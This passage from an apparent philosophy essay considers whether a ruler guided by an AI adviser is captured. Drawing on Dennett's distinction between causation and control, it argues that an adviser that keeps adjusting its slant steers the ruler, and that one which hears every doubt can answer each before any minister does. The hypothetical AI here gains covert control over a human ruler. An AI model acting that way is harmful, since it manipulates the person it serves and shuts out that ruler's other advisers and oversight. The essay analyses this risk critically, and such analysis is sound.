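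The laws may be excellent this year because the adviser's slant happens to be benevolent. But an update could change that slant, and a captured ruler would follow the new one, so the laws could get worse.

### No ruler's values were ever self-made

Every ruler's convictions come from parents, teachers, books and accidents. A final objection is that it therefore makes no sense to worry that an AI supplied some of them. But none of the main accounts, except perhaps incompatibilist ones, requires a ruler to have created their own values.

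Dennett's *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its course after firing, whereas a drone pilot can steer throughout the flight. A strict father or a military academy that shapes a future ruler is somewhat like the gunner, because the shaping is over by the time the ruler takes office. The adviser in D is more like the pilot, because it watches how the ruler responds and adjusts. Humans can also have this kind of influence. A father who still talks to the ruler every day has more control over the country than one who died twenty years ago, even if both instilled the same values.

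The objection is therefore more about where the ruler's values came from than about who controls the regime. Even if nobody chooses the values they start with, we can still ask whether anything is correcting the ruler's course now, and on whose behalf.

Dennett also agrees with the writer Sam Harris's remark, "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings," but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who would turn one into a puppet, which requires keeping one's thinking private. The ruler most needs privacy from the adviser, because a ruler who tells the adviser every doubt gives it the chance to answer each one before any minister has heard it.
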